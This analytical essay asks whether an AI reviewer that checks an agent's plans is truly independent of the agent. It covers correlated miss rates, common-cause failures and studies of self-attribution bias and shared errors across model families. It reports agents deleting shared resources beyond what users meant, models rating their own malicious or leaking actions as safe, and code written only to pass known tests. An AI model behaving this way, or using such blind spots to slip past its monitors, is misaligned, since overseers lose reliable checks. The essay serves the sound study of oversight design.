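# Whether an AI that assesses risks can be independent of the AI whose plans it reviews

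## Planner, reviewer and operator: what is to be kept separate

An AI agent is a system, usually based on a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and paying invoices, with little human supervision. Some organisations now place a second AI between the agent and its actions. The agent, called the planner, proposes what to do, and the second AI, called the reviewer, judges whether the proposal is safe enough to carry out and may block it. People who design such arrangements often call the reviewer independent and hope it will notice dangers the planner overlooked. Whether it does depends on what the two systems have in common and who is in charge of them.

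The idea of separating these roles draws on three proposals from AI safety research. Eric Drexler suggested dividing large tasks among many AI systems, so that diverse models draft plans, diverse critics help choose among them and other agents carry out the chosen steps. Seth Herd, in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, proposed having a fresh instance of a language model, with no memory of how the plan was made, criticise each plan before the agent acts on it. Yoshua Bengio has argued for a guardrail without goals of its own, which estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

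The case for having a machine review agents' actions is that agents propose them faster and in greater numbers than people can read, and that people who must approve one after another stop checking them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study Anthropic ran on its own product, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

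### One deletion, two opinions

Suppose a retailer asks its AI agent in late November to cut the cost of storing data. The customer database includes 40,000 records that a program reads every December to work out which customers still hold a valid warranty. The planner searches the database and finds that no program has opened these records since the access log began in January, so it classes them as unused and proposes to delete them permanently. The reviewer must judge whether the deletion is safe.

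The planner has already missed the danger in a harmful proposal, and the customers lose their warranties only if the reviewer misses it too. The figure that matters is therefore the reviewer's catch rate on the planner's misses, which is the share of those harmful proposals that the reviewer stops. A reviewer can score well on a general test of dangerous commands and still have a poor catch rate on these misses if it mostly stops commands the planner would never have proposed.

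The operator, here the retailer, runs the reviewer and can configure, replace or overrule it. A model's developer is the company that trained it. One company may be both operator and developer, and may have trained both the planner and the reviewer.

The deletion is invented, but it resembles real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent issued a command to delete every branch on the remote server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic also describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. The reviewer it built to stop such actions is a Claude model, like the agent it checks.

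### How a model is made, and what two models can share

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey with more than 100 contributing experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, code and images, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed this material to a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

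Post-training adapts the base model to a use. Developers may train it further on worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The next stage is integration, in which someone adds written instructions, tools such as database access, filters, and software that lets the model work through a task in many steps. Different companies can handle different stages, so a retailer's agent may well run on a model that the retailer had no part in training.

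Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same survey's estimate. Hardly anyone will spend that on a reviewer alone, so a company that wants one has a strong reason to start from a model it already has.

The two systems can then have more or less in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem 2026) lists six things that two AI roles can share. The first four roughly follow the stages of building an AI system, and the last two concern how the reviewer checks. The right-hand column applies the list to the retailer.

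| What the two can share | In detail | What could go wrong with the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same public text and code | Both models learned from manuals that treat unread records as safe to delete |
| Model lineage | One base model, or a common "teacher" model | Both take an ambiguous table name to mean old test data |
| Later training and vendor | The same rewards and safety examples | Both lean towards getting the job finished |
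| Tools and context | The same instructions, database connection and log | Both see a log that starts in January |
| Method of checking | Two learned models, as against a model and a fixed program | Neither runs a plain search for programs that mention the records |
| Basis of the check | The same expectation or written rule | Both apply "delete what is unused", and nobody wrote down that warranties need the records |

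Buying the reviewer from a different supplier only partly separates it from the planner. It changes the later training and part of the lineage, as Ghanem points out, but suppliers typically train on overlapping public data. Models from different companies can also share lineage through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even agents that share no model can depend on the same software. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the example of two agents from different vendors that reach their tools through the same connector, so a fault in it affects both.

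An operator often cannot find out how much its two systems share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, public knowledge of how developers build their most advanced models is limited, partly because companies protect trade secrets. Ghanem and Al-Bander do not count two systems as independent when what they share is unknown, and that rule seems right for an irreversible deletion.

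### Three meanings of "independent"

The errors of a planner and a reviewer are statistically independent if learning that the planner missed a danger gives no reason to expect the reviewer to miss it too. Ghanem stresses that this is a property of the pair. The same reviewer may tend to miss the same dangers as one planner but not as another, so a supplier can't promise "an independent reviewer" without knowing what it will review.

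Two systems are causally independent if neither can affect what the other concludes. Herd uses independence in this sense. He compares the fresh instance to a newcomer who reviews a committee's plan without having attended its meetings, and he concedes that the plan's own description can still carry bias, or even a planted instruction to approve. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) requires a stricter separation for AI agents that write software. The verifier does not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The builder receives examples of inputs on which its program fails but never the verifier's tests, because an agent that knew the tests could write code that does nothing but pass them.

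A reviewer is organisationally independent if nobody with a stake in the plan controls it. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking critical software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and Sion and April adapt all three to AI agents. In their version, managerial independence means that the builder's control software does not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with a requirement that the verifier's objective not be tied to the builder's success.

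Any one of the three kinds of independence can hold without the other two. Suppose the retailer's storage team, which has a savings target to meet, runs the reviewer. The team uses a fresh copy of the planner's model and shows it the proposal and the access log, but not the planner's reasoning. The planner has no contact with the copy and cannot see its tests, so the reviewer is causally independent of the planner. But the copy is liable to draw the same wrong conclusion from the log as the planner, and the team could overrule it if it did object.

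In another version of this case, a consumer body appoints and pays an outside auditor to review the plan, so nobody who gains from the deletion controls the review. But the auditor licenses the same base model as the retailer and lets it read the planner's explanation, which emphasises that there has been no access for eleven months. Although the reviewer is organisationally independent, it approves the deletion. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be independent of each other in every way the IEEE standard lists, yet use the same model and share its blind spots.

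It is harder to construct an example with only statistical independence. Suppose the storage team controls the review again and chooses an unrelated model that checks every deletion against the company's calendar of scheduled jobs. This reviewer errs when someone has forgotten to enter a job, which is unrelated to where the planner errs. The planner attaches the same reassuring note to every proposal, which makes the reviewer slightly more lenient on all of them. The planner therefore influences the verdicts, but the reviewer is no more likely to miss a problem that the planner missed than any other. In November the reviewer finds the warranty job in the calendar and objects, but the storage team is behind on its target and deletes the records anyway.

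The share of the planner's misses that the reviewer catches thus depends mostly on statistical independence, while whether a catch stops anything depends on organisational independence. Causal independence removes one way the two can come to make the same errors, and it matters most where a planner might argue for a bad plan. A reviewer can be independent in all three senses and still be incompetent. A coin toss, for example, is fully independent of the planner, but it would stop half of the planner's misses along with half of all the harmless proposals. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly warn that a high grade for independence under their own scheme for grading audits does not certify that the audited system is safe.

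There is some evidence on how much causal separation achieves by itself. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three software services that must remember earlier requests, then compared the builder's own tests with those of a verifier that started from a fresh context. The verifier detected more of the faults, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). Using a verifier from another provider did not increase detection further. A different model might still help with other kinds of error. The builder's programs were correct before the faults were planted, so the study measured how thoroughly each set of tests covered a program. It could not show whether a second model notices a misunderstanding held by the first, and the retailer's planner has such a misunderstanding.

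### Four channels of dependence

A reviewer can depend on a planner, or on the people behind it, in four ways: through training, evidence, incentives and control.

Training can make the planner and the reviewer alike if they share data, a base model or post-training. This happens before anyone writes a plan, and an operator can do little about it by rewording the reviewer's instructions.

Evidence is what the reviewer looks at when it decides. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) considers an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. It defines a source as one independent record against which a monitor can check the payment, such as the invoice, the company's own file on the vendor, or the supplier's portal. By this measure, three AI judges that all read the same document count as one monitor. Five reviewers from five developers could all approve the retailer's deletion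 if they all read the log that begins in January, whereas one mediocre reviewer that had the job calendar might stop it.

The two channels need separate remedies. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, argues that a reviewer from another model family shares fewer errors with the model that wrote the code, but that without an outside statement of what the code is for, it can only compare code with code. It cannot find a requirement that nobody wrote down. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a reviewer should know who could have altered a record and, separately, how much the record covers. The retailer's log is accurate and nobody tampered with it, but it covers only eleven months.

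A reviewer's incentives come from what its training and daily use reward. Sion and April observe that a verifier rewarded when the software passes every check has the same incentive as the builder. They also forbid their verifier to repair the defects it finds, because a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder. Two models with no data or ancestor in common can still be biased the same way if both are rewarded for the same outcome. If the retailer keeps adjusting its reviewer until staff stop complaining about blocked work, it may end up with a reviewer that approves deletions.

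Control is the power to configure the reviewer, replace it, switch it off or ignore it. The operator usually holds that power, but the planner can gain some of it, for instance when the planner's own software decides whether to call the reviewer. The company under review can gain some too. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that an auditor may be independent while the auditing agent runs on the audited company's machines, holds the company's credentials, or takes in tool outputs that can steer the agent. Whoever has control can defeat a review even if the reviewer makes no error, as happened when the storage team read the objection and deleted the records.

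## How much a second reviewer adds when failures are shared

A reviewer's objection prevents harm only if someone acts on it, but the reviewer has to raise it first. The share of the planner's misses that the reviewer catches depends on p, the share of all harmful proposals that the planner fails to recognise; r, the share that the reviewer fails to recognise; and the miss correlation ρ, which measures how strongly the two systems' misses fall on the same proposals. At ρ = 0 their misses are statistically independent, and at ρ = 1 they miss exactly the same proposals.

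### From miss rates to a catch rate

If the misses are uncorrelated, both systems miss a harmful proposal with probability pr. A positive correlation raises that probability, and the definition of correlation gives the amount. For two yes-or-no events, ρ is the excess of the joint probability over pr, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1−p)), so

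P(both miss) = pr + ρ√(p(1−p)r(1−r)).

To get from all harmful proposals to the planner's misses, Ghanem and Al-Bander divide the joint probability by p, which gives the share of those misses that the reviewer misses too. Subtracting that share from 1 gives

catch rate on the planner's misses = 1 − r − ρ√((1−p)r(1−r)/p).

Suppose the planner and the reviewer each miss 10% of harmful proposals. Out of 1,000 such proposals, the planner misses 100. If the two systems' misses are uncorrelated, the reviewer catches 90 of those 100. If the correlation (ρ) is 0.44, a value that Ghanem and Al-Bander infer from a panel of nine AI judges, the reviewer catches about 50. At ρ = 0.9, it catches 9. The reviewer scores 90% on a general test in all three cases.

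The table keeps the planner's miss rate at 10% and adds some weaker reviewers.

| Reviewer's miss rate | Miss correlation ρ | Catch rate on the planner's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 9% |
| 40% | 0 | 60% |
| 40% | 0.10 | 45% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0% |
| 60% | 0 | 40% |

A reviewer that misses 40% of dangers, but misses them independently of the planner, catches more of the planner's misses than a far more skilled reviewer whose misses correlate with the planner's at ρ = 0.44. Independence can therefore outweigh skill, but the advantage is fragile. It disappears if the skilled reviewer's correlation with the planner falls below a third, or if the weaker reviewer's rises from 0 to about 0.07. A reviewer that misses 60% of dangers catches fewer of the planner's misses than this skilled reviewer, even if it misses them independently.

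In the row with a catch rate of zero, the correlation is only 0.41 because the planner and the reviewer miss different numbers of proposals. The planner misses 100 in 1,000 and the reviewer misses 400. Even if the 400 include all of the planner's 100, the reviewer has another 300 misses of its own, so ρ cannot rise above 0.41. An operator who reads 0.41 as "mostly independent" could be relying on a reviewer that catches none of the planner's misses.

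Such a reviewer can even increase the share of approved proposals that are harmful. Suppose the planner passes on 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer misses all 10 but blocks 50 harmless ones. The harmful share rises from 1% to 1.05%. Ghanem and Al-Bander take this point from Taiko Toeda, of the Tokyo firm MOBIUS, who analysed two checks in a row. Their own model leaves out false alarms, as they acknowledge, and so does the formula above.

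### More reviewers, and what they have in common

An operator whose reviewer catches too little might add more reviewers. The effective number of reviewers is the number with uncorrelated errors that would be worth as much as the correlated panel. If each of n reviewers misses a share p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average verdict is p(1−p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n−1)ρ. An uncorrelated panel of size m would have variance p(1−p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

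effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

If reviewers' failures have correlation ρ, n reviewers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.44, nine reviewers are equivalent to two independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.2. At ρ = 0.9, the limit is 1.1. Survey statisticians use the same formula to correct for people who answer alike because they live in the same place.

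Engineers who install backup parts have long faced a similar limit. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because of something they share. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. Reliability engineers express the danger as the beta factor, β, the share of a part's failures that have a common cause.

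Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this model to AI reviewers. With probability γ, something the planner and the reviewer share makes both miss a problem. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. Each system's miss rate is then p = γ + (1−γ)q, and both miss with probability γ + (1−γ)q². In this model, β = γ/p. Each shared component, such as a base model or a connector, adds its own chance of a common miss, so removing one lowers β.

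The engineering standard IEC 61508 gives expected beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of deliberately different design. With a beta factor of 0.05 and miss rates of 10%, a reviewer would catch 86% of the planner's misses. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a beta factor of 0.46, about ten times as high, and the reviewer would then catch only about 51%. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the comparison as only indicative, because the judges in that panel scored text and did not audit anything.

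In this model, two systems with nothing in common have uncorrelated misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this an assumption, and an experiment from the 1980s gives good reason to doubt it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The experiment concerned N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again now that language models make programs cheap to write. They hope that the teams will make different mistakes, so that the correct versions outvote the faulty one.

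Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from one specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

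Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 inputs on which two or more failed, a tenth of the actual number.

One pair of programs shows how shared failures can weaken a review. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Tested alone, program 20 was right 99.9% of the time, but as a reviewer it would have had no correct answer for any input on which program 8 failed. With the roles exchanged, program 8 was right on 613 of the 936 inputs on which program 20 failed, a catch rate of 65%. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59 in both directions, so an operator cannot use it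 alone to decide which program should review the other.

A common education at one university does not explain the overlap, because in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities. Some students made errors in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. The student with the most experience of comparable systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also wrote a program with several shared faults.

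About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and also that compilers and tests may catch mistakes unique to one program but miss the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, testing two systems separately until both are excellent could make their remaining errors more alike.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. A second version can still help when failures are shared. A review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*, reports that groups of three of these programs,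 deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. The review also describes an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. A version that failed independently would have masked far more, but 70% is still useful to anyone who needs the failures stopped.

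### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programmers who work without contact can produce programs that fail together. They define the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on x. They treat two programmers working independently as two independent random picks from those programs. On a particular x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and because the picks are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)².

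In use, though, nobody knows which input will come next. The joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate that independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Since real problems nearly always have easy and hard parts, two separately written programs will nearly always fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins that come up tails 40% of the time in one setting and 60% in another. If each setting is equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails in 26% of tosses rather than the 25% that independence predicts.

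The effect is small for the coins because their odds hardly change. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with larger differences. A program receives a trivial input 99% of the time and one of four harder inputs the rest of the time. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but they both fail 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times as often. A second program that is right on 99.4% of inputs thus succeeds on only 36% of the first one's failures. When the first program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the second program receives the same input.

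The retailer's two systems could have this problem even if they shared no model, data or vendor. Suppose 800 of 1,000 harmful proposals are so obvious that no system misses them, and the other 200 are so obscure that any system misses each with probability one half. The planner misses 100 of the obscure proposals, and the reviewer catches half of those. When both systems have the same average miss rate p, the correlation between their misses is the variance of θ divided by p(1−p). Here it is 0.44, the same as for the panel of AI judges, so a correlation of that size does not prove that two systems share a component.

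Adding versions of a program reduces failures less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs in which the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote of five versions then fails about a hundred times less often than a single version. If failures were independent, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion runs takes seventeen versions, rather than the five that would be enough with independent failures.

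Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot establish that the variance in a particular project is too small to matter. They also argue that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence. The burden of proof then falls on whoever claims that a second program, or a second reviewer, will fail independently.

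### Methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population, and so find the same inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let an organisation prescribe different methods to the two teams, such as different languages or testing routines. Method A then has its own difficulty function θ_A, and method B has θ_B. On a given input both programs fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

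P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half the retailer's harmful proposals are dangerous for a technical reason and half for a business reason, such as a warranty. The planner misses 2% of the technical dangers and 18% of the business ones, or 10% overall. Three reviewers could each score 90% on a general test but catch different shares of the planner's misses. A reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses as the planner catches 84% of them. A reviewer that misses 10% of each kind catches 90%, the rate expected if the two failed independently. A reviewer that misses 18% of the technical dangers and 2% of the business ones catches 96%.

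The same mathematics applies to hardware. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that parts fail together more often than independence predicts whenever their chance of failing varies with the conditions they work in, and that deliberately different parts can in theory fail together less often than independence predicts. This does not show that a given pair of methods will have a negative covariance. Separate teams at two universities did not produce one by chance, and choosing a reviewer from a different vendor does not ensure one. To look for one, an operator would have to find out which kinds of danger the planner tends to miss and choose a reviewer that is good at catching them.

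### The dispute over a floor

An operator might still prefer to run many copies of a reviewer it already has and let any one of them block a proposal. A harmful plan then goes through only if every reviewer misses it. In the common-cause model, k reviewers that share components with the planner all miss with probability γ + (1−γ)qᵏ. As the panel grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but γ stays the same. For p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.44, γ is 4.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander concluded that no panel of this kind could get below that rate, whereas a single reviewer with uncorrelated misses would reduce the joint miss rate to 1%.

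Toeda repeated their calculations and objected that the 4.6% does not follow from the data. A miss rate and a pairwise correlation determine how often one system misses and how often two miss together, but not how often three do. The common-cause model fits these two figures by including some dangers that every reviewer is certain to miss. A model in which difficulty varies smoothly from one danger to the next fits them equally well, and it sets no floor on how often all the reviewers miss together.

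| Number of reviewers | All miss, if there is a floor of 4.6% | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and now call 4.6% the highest floor the data allow. They also accept Toeda's second objection, that the rival reviewer, whose misses are wholly uncorrelated, is an ideal no operator can obtain. They still expect some floor if some dangers get past every reviewer in a model family, as a planted instruction would if it hijacked them all. A single correlation coefficient cannot capture how the reviewers fail together here, and Eckhardt and Lee doubted as early as 1985 that one could do so for programs.

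Whether extra reviewers are worth an operator's money depends heavily on which model is right. If the planner's misses follow the same pattern as the reviewers', one reviewer catches 51% of them in either model. Eight reviewers catch 54% if the floor is 4.6%, and 91% if difficulty varies smoothly. The seven extra reviewers therefore add either 3 percentage points or 40, and no amount of data on pairs would show which.

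The effect of adding reviewers also depends on the voting rule. If any single objection blocks a plan, only dangers that every reviewer is certain to miss keep the miss rate from approaching zero as the panel grows. Under a majority vote, as Eckhardt and Lee's analysis implies, any danger that more than half of such reviewers would miss becomes harder to stop as the panel grows. In the example with 200 obscure proposals, each of which any system misses half the time, a majority vote leaves the miss rate at 10% for a panel of any odd size, while a rule of one objection brings it close to zero. But under the one-objection rule, each added reviewer can also block a safe plan by raising a false alarm.

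Only panels of three or more can show whether there is a floor, and three may not be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that three reviewers would all miss 3.33% of dangers with a floor of 1%, and 3.20% with no floor. Telling those two rates apart would take roughly 145,000 harmful test proposals by a standard sample-size calculation (5% significance, 80% power), even if the pairwise figures were known exactly. Telling 4.65% from 3.20% would take about 1,300. With nine reviewers, the joint miss rate would be about 1.5% with a floor of 1% and 0.94% without one, and telling those apart would take about 2,500 proposals.

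## What a shared base model and shared training data do to a reviewer

These calculations need a value for ρ, which only experiments on real models can supply. The cheapest reviewer for an operator is a second copy of the planner's model. Because the two have identical training, the correlation should be highest between them. Still, the argument for using a copy is stronger than it looks, and some evidence supports it.

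### The case for a second copy

In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, Seth Herd proposes that the agent's software send a fresh language model instance scripted questions about each plan, such as how it could fail and what its worst side effect might be. The software would then have more instances estimate how likely each failure is, average their estimates, and bring in a person if the danger exceeds a set threshold.

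Using a new instance of the same model to review a plan is appealing largely because it is inexpensive. Developers already have reason to pay for a check on whether the plan will work, and asking about harm as well adds little to that expense. A new instance also starts without whatever went wrong in the conversation that produced the plan. Herd argues that a planner that intended harm would have to outsmart a system of other instances.

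Criticism is also a different task from planning. The retailer's planner was looking for records that nobody used. If a fresh instance is asked only what the deletion might break, it could think of a job that runs once a year, even though it knows no more than the planner.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) gives some evidence that checking is easier than solving. In its experiments, models that chose among several answers typically did better than models that produced a single answer. But choosing the best of several answers is easier than noticing that a plan is dangerous when there are no others to compare it with.

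The advantage of reviewing an action in a new conversation is better documented. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge the same action once as their own output earlier in the conversation and once when a user presented it in a new conversation. The models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

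The bias also made the models worse at telling good code from bad. They rated a working piece of code above a failing one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, 92% of the time when they rated their own code one turn after writing it, and 89% of the time when they rated it within the same reply. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Herd's fresh instance avoids this bias because it receives the plan in a new conversation.

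A fresh instance of a model has the same abilities and gaps as the original. Herd acknowledges that language models have dramatic blind spots, and he does not think the review is reliable enough to let an agent run unattended. He also suggests rotating in different types of model, mainly to make collusion harder.

### When a model checks its own answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a planner and a reviewer. In it, 37 models answered questions from nine sets, ranging from Sudoku to social science. Models then judged whether answers were right, whether the answers were their own, came from other models in their family, or came from other families. The judging model saw only the problem and the final answer, much like Herd's fresh instance.

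The main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero. Gain was lowest when models checked their own answers, somewhat higher when they checked answers from other models in their family, and highest when they checked answers from other families. For the newer families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-checking was close to zero.

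More capable models judged more answers correctly overall. But models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers, and a slightly smaller share of other families'. The share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects corresponds to the catch rate on the planner's misses. So as a planner improves, a copy of it can become worse at catching the planner's mistakes while scoring higher on a general test.

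Lu and colleagues suspect that the newer models already check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 or 2% for two older model families. If that is the explanation, the errors left in a finished answer are mostly ones that the model's own checking can't find, even when repeated.

The study counts a base model and its post-trained version as two families, so models from different families can share a base model. All the models were fairly small compared with commercial ones, and a wrong answer in Sudoku is very different from a harmful deletion.

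### The same wrong answers

Checking across model families works better, but the families' errors are still not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure excludes questions that both answer correctly, since any two good models would agree on those. The data came from two public leaderboards: Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

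On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

A reviewer that works out its own answer and objects whenever the planner's answer differs can raise a useful alarm even when it is wrong, provided it is wrong in a different way. If errors were random, it would object in 67% of the cases where both are wrong. At the rate of agreement between models on HELM, it would object in 40% of them.

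Having the same developer made little difference. After accounting for accuracy, it raised the rate at which two models agreed on their errors by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a common architecture added another 8. Accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés suited jobs, using 1,800 pairs of applicant and job. The models' errors were highly correlated there too, but having the same developer had no clear effect.

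Some pairs of models agreed far more often than these averages suggest. Two models from Meta's Llama line, one of which can also read images, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. They are about the closest example in the data to two products of one base model. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator that paired those two to get an independent reviewer would in effect have the same model in both roles.

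Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of such overlap called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It first finds how often two models would agree if each drew its answers at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. It then removes the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

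CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 81%, CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.45. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree only as often as their accuracy implies, and a negative value means they agree less often. Unlike ρ, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, but this difference disappears for yes-or-no verdicts because they have only one wrong answer.

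Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it by this measure. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models earn high scores and also resemble accurate judges. But with accuracy held constant, similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65. One large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

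More capable models also make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. They found that harder questions explained little of the trend, and they do not claim to know the cause.

Better models can fail together less often even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose a planner and a reviewer each miss 20% of dangers, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. They both miss the same 8.8% of dangers, and the reviewer catches 56% of the planner's misses. If progress cuts each model's miss rate to 5% but raises the correlation to 0.6, they both miss only 3.1% of dangers, and the reviewer catches 38% of the planner's misses. The pair is safer, mostly because the planner misses less, and the reviewer contributes less.

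### Nine judges and about two votes

Ghanem and Al-Bander took their correlation of 0.44 from a panel that Kohli (2026) assembled in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

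The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. They were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 on two similar sets of questions, and to 2.0 on a task of choosing the better of two answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

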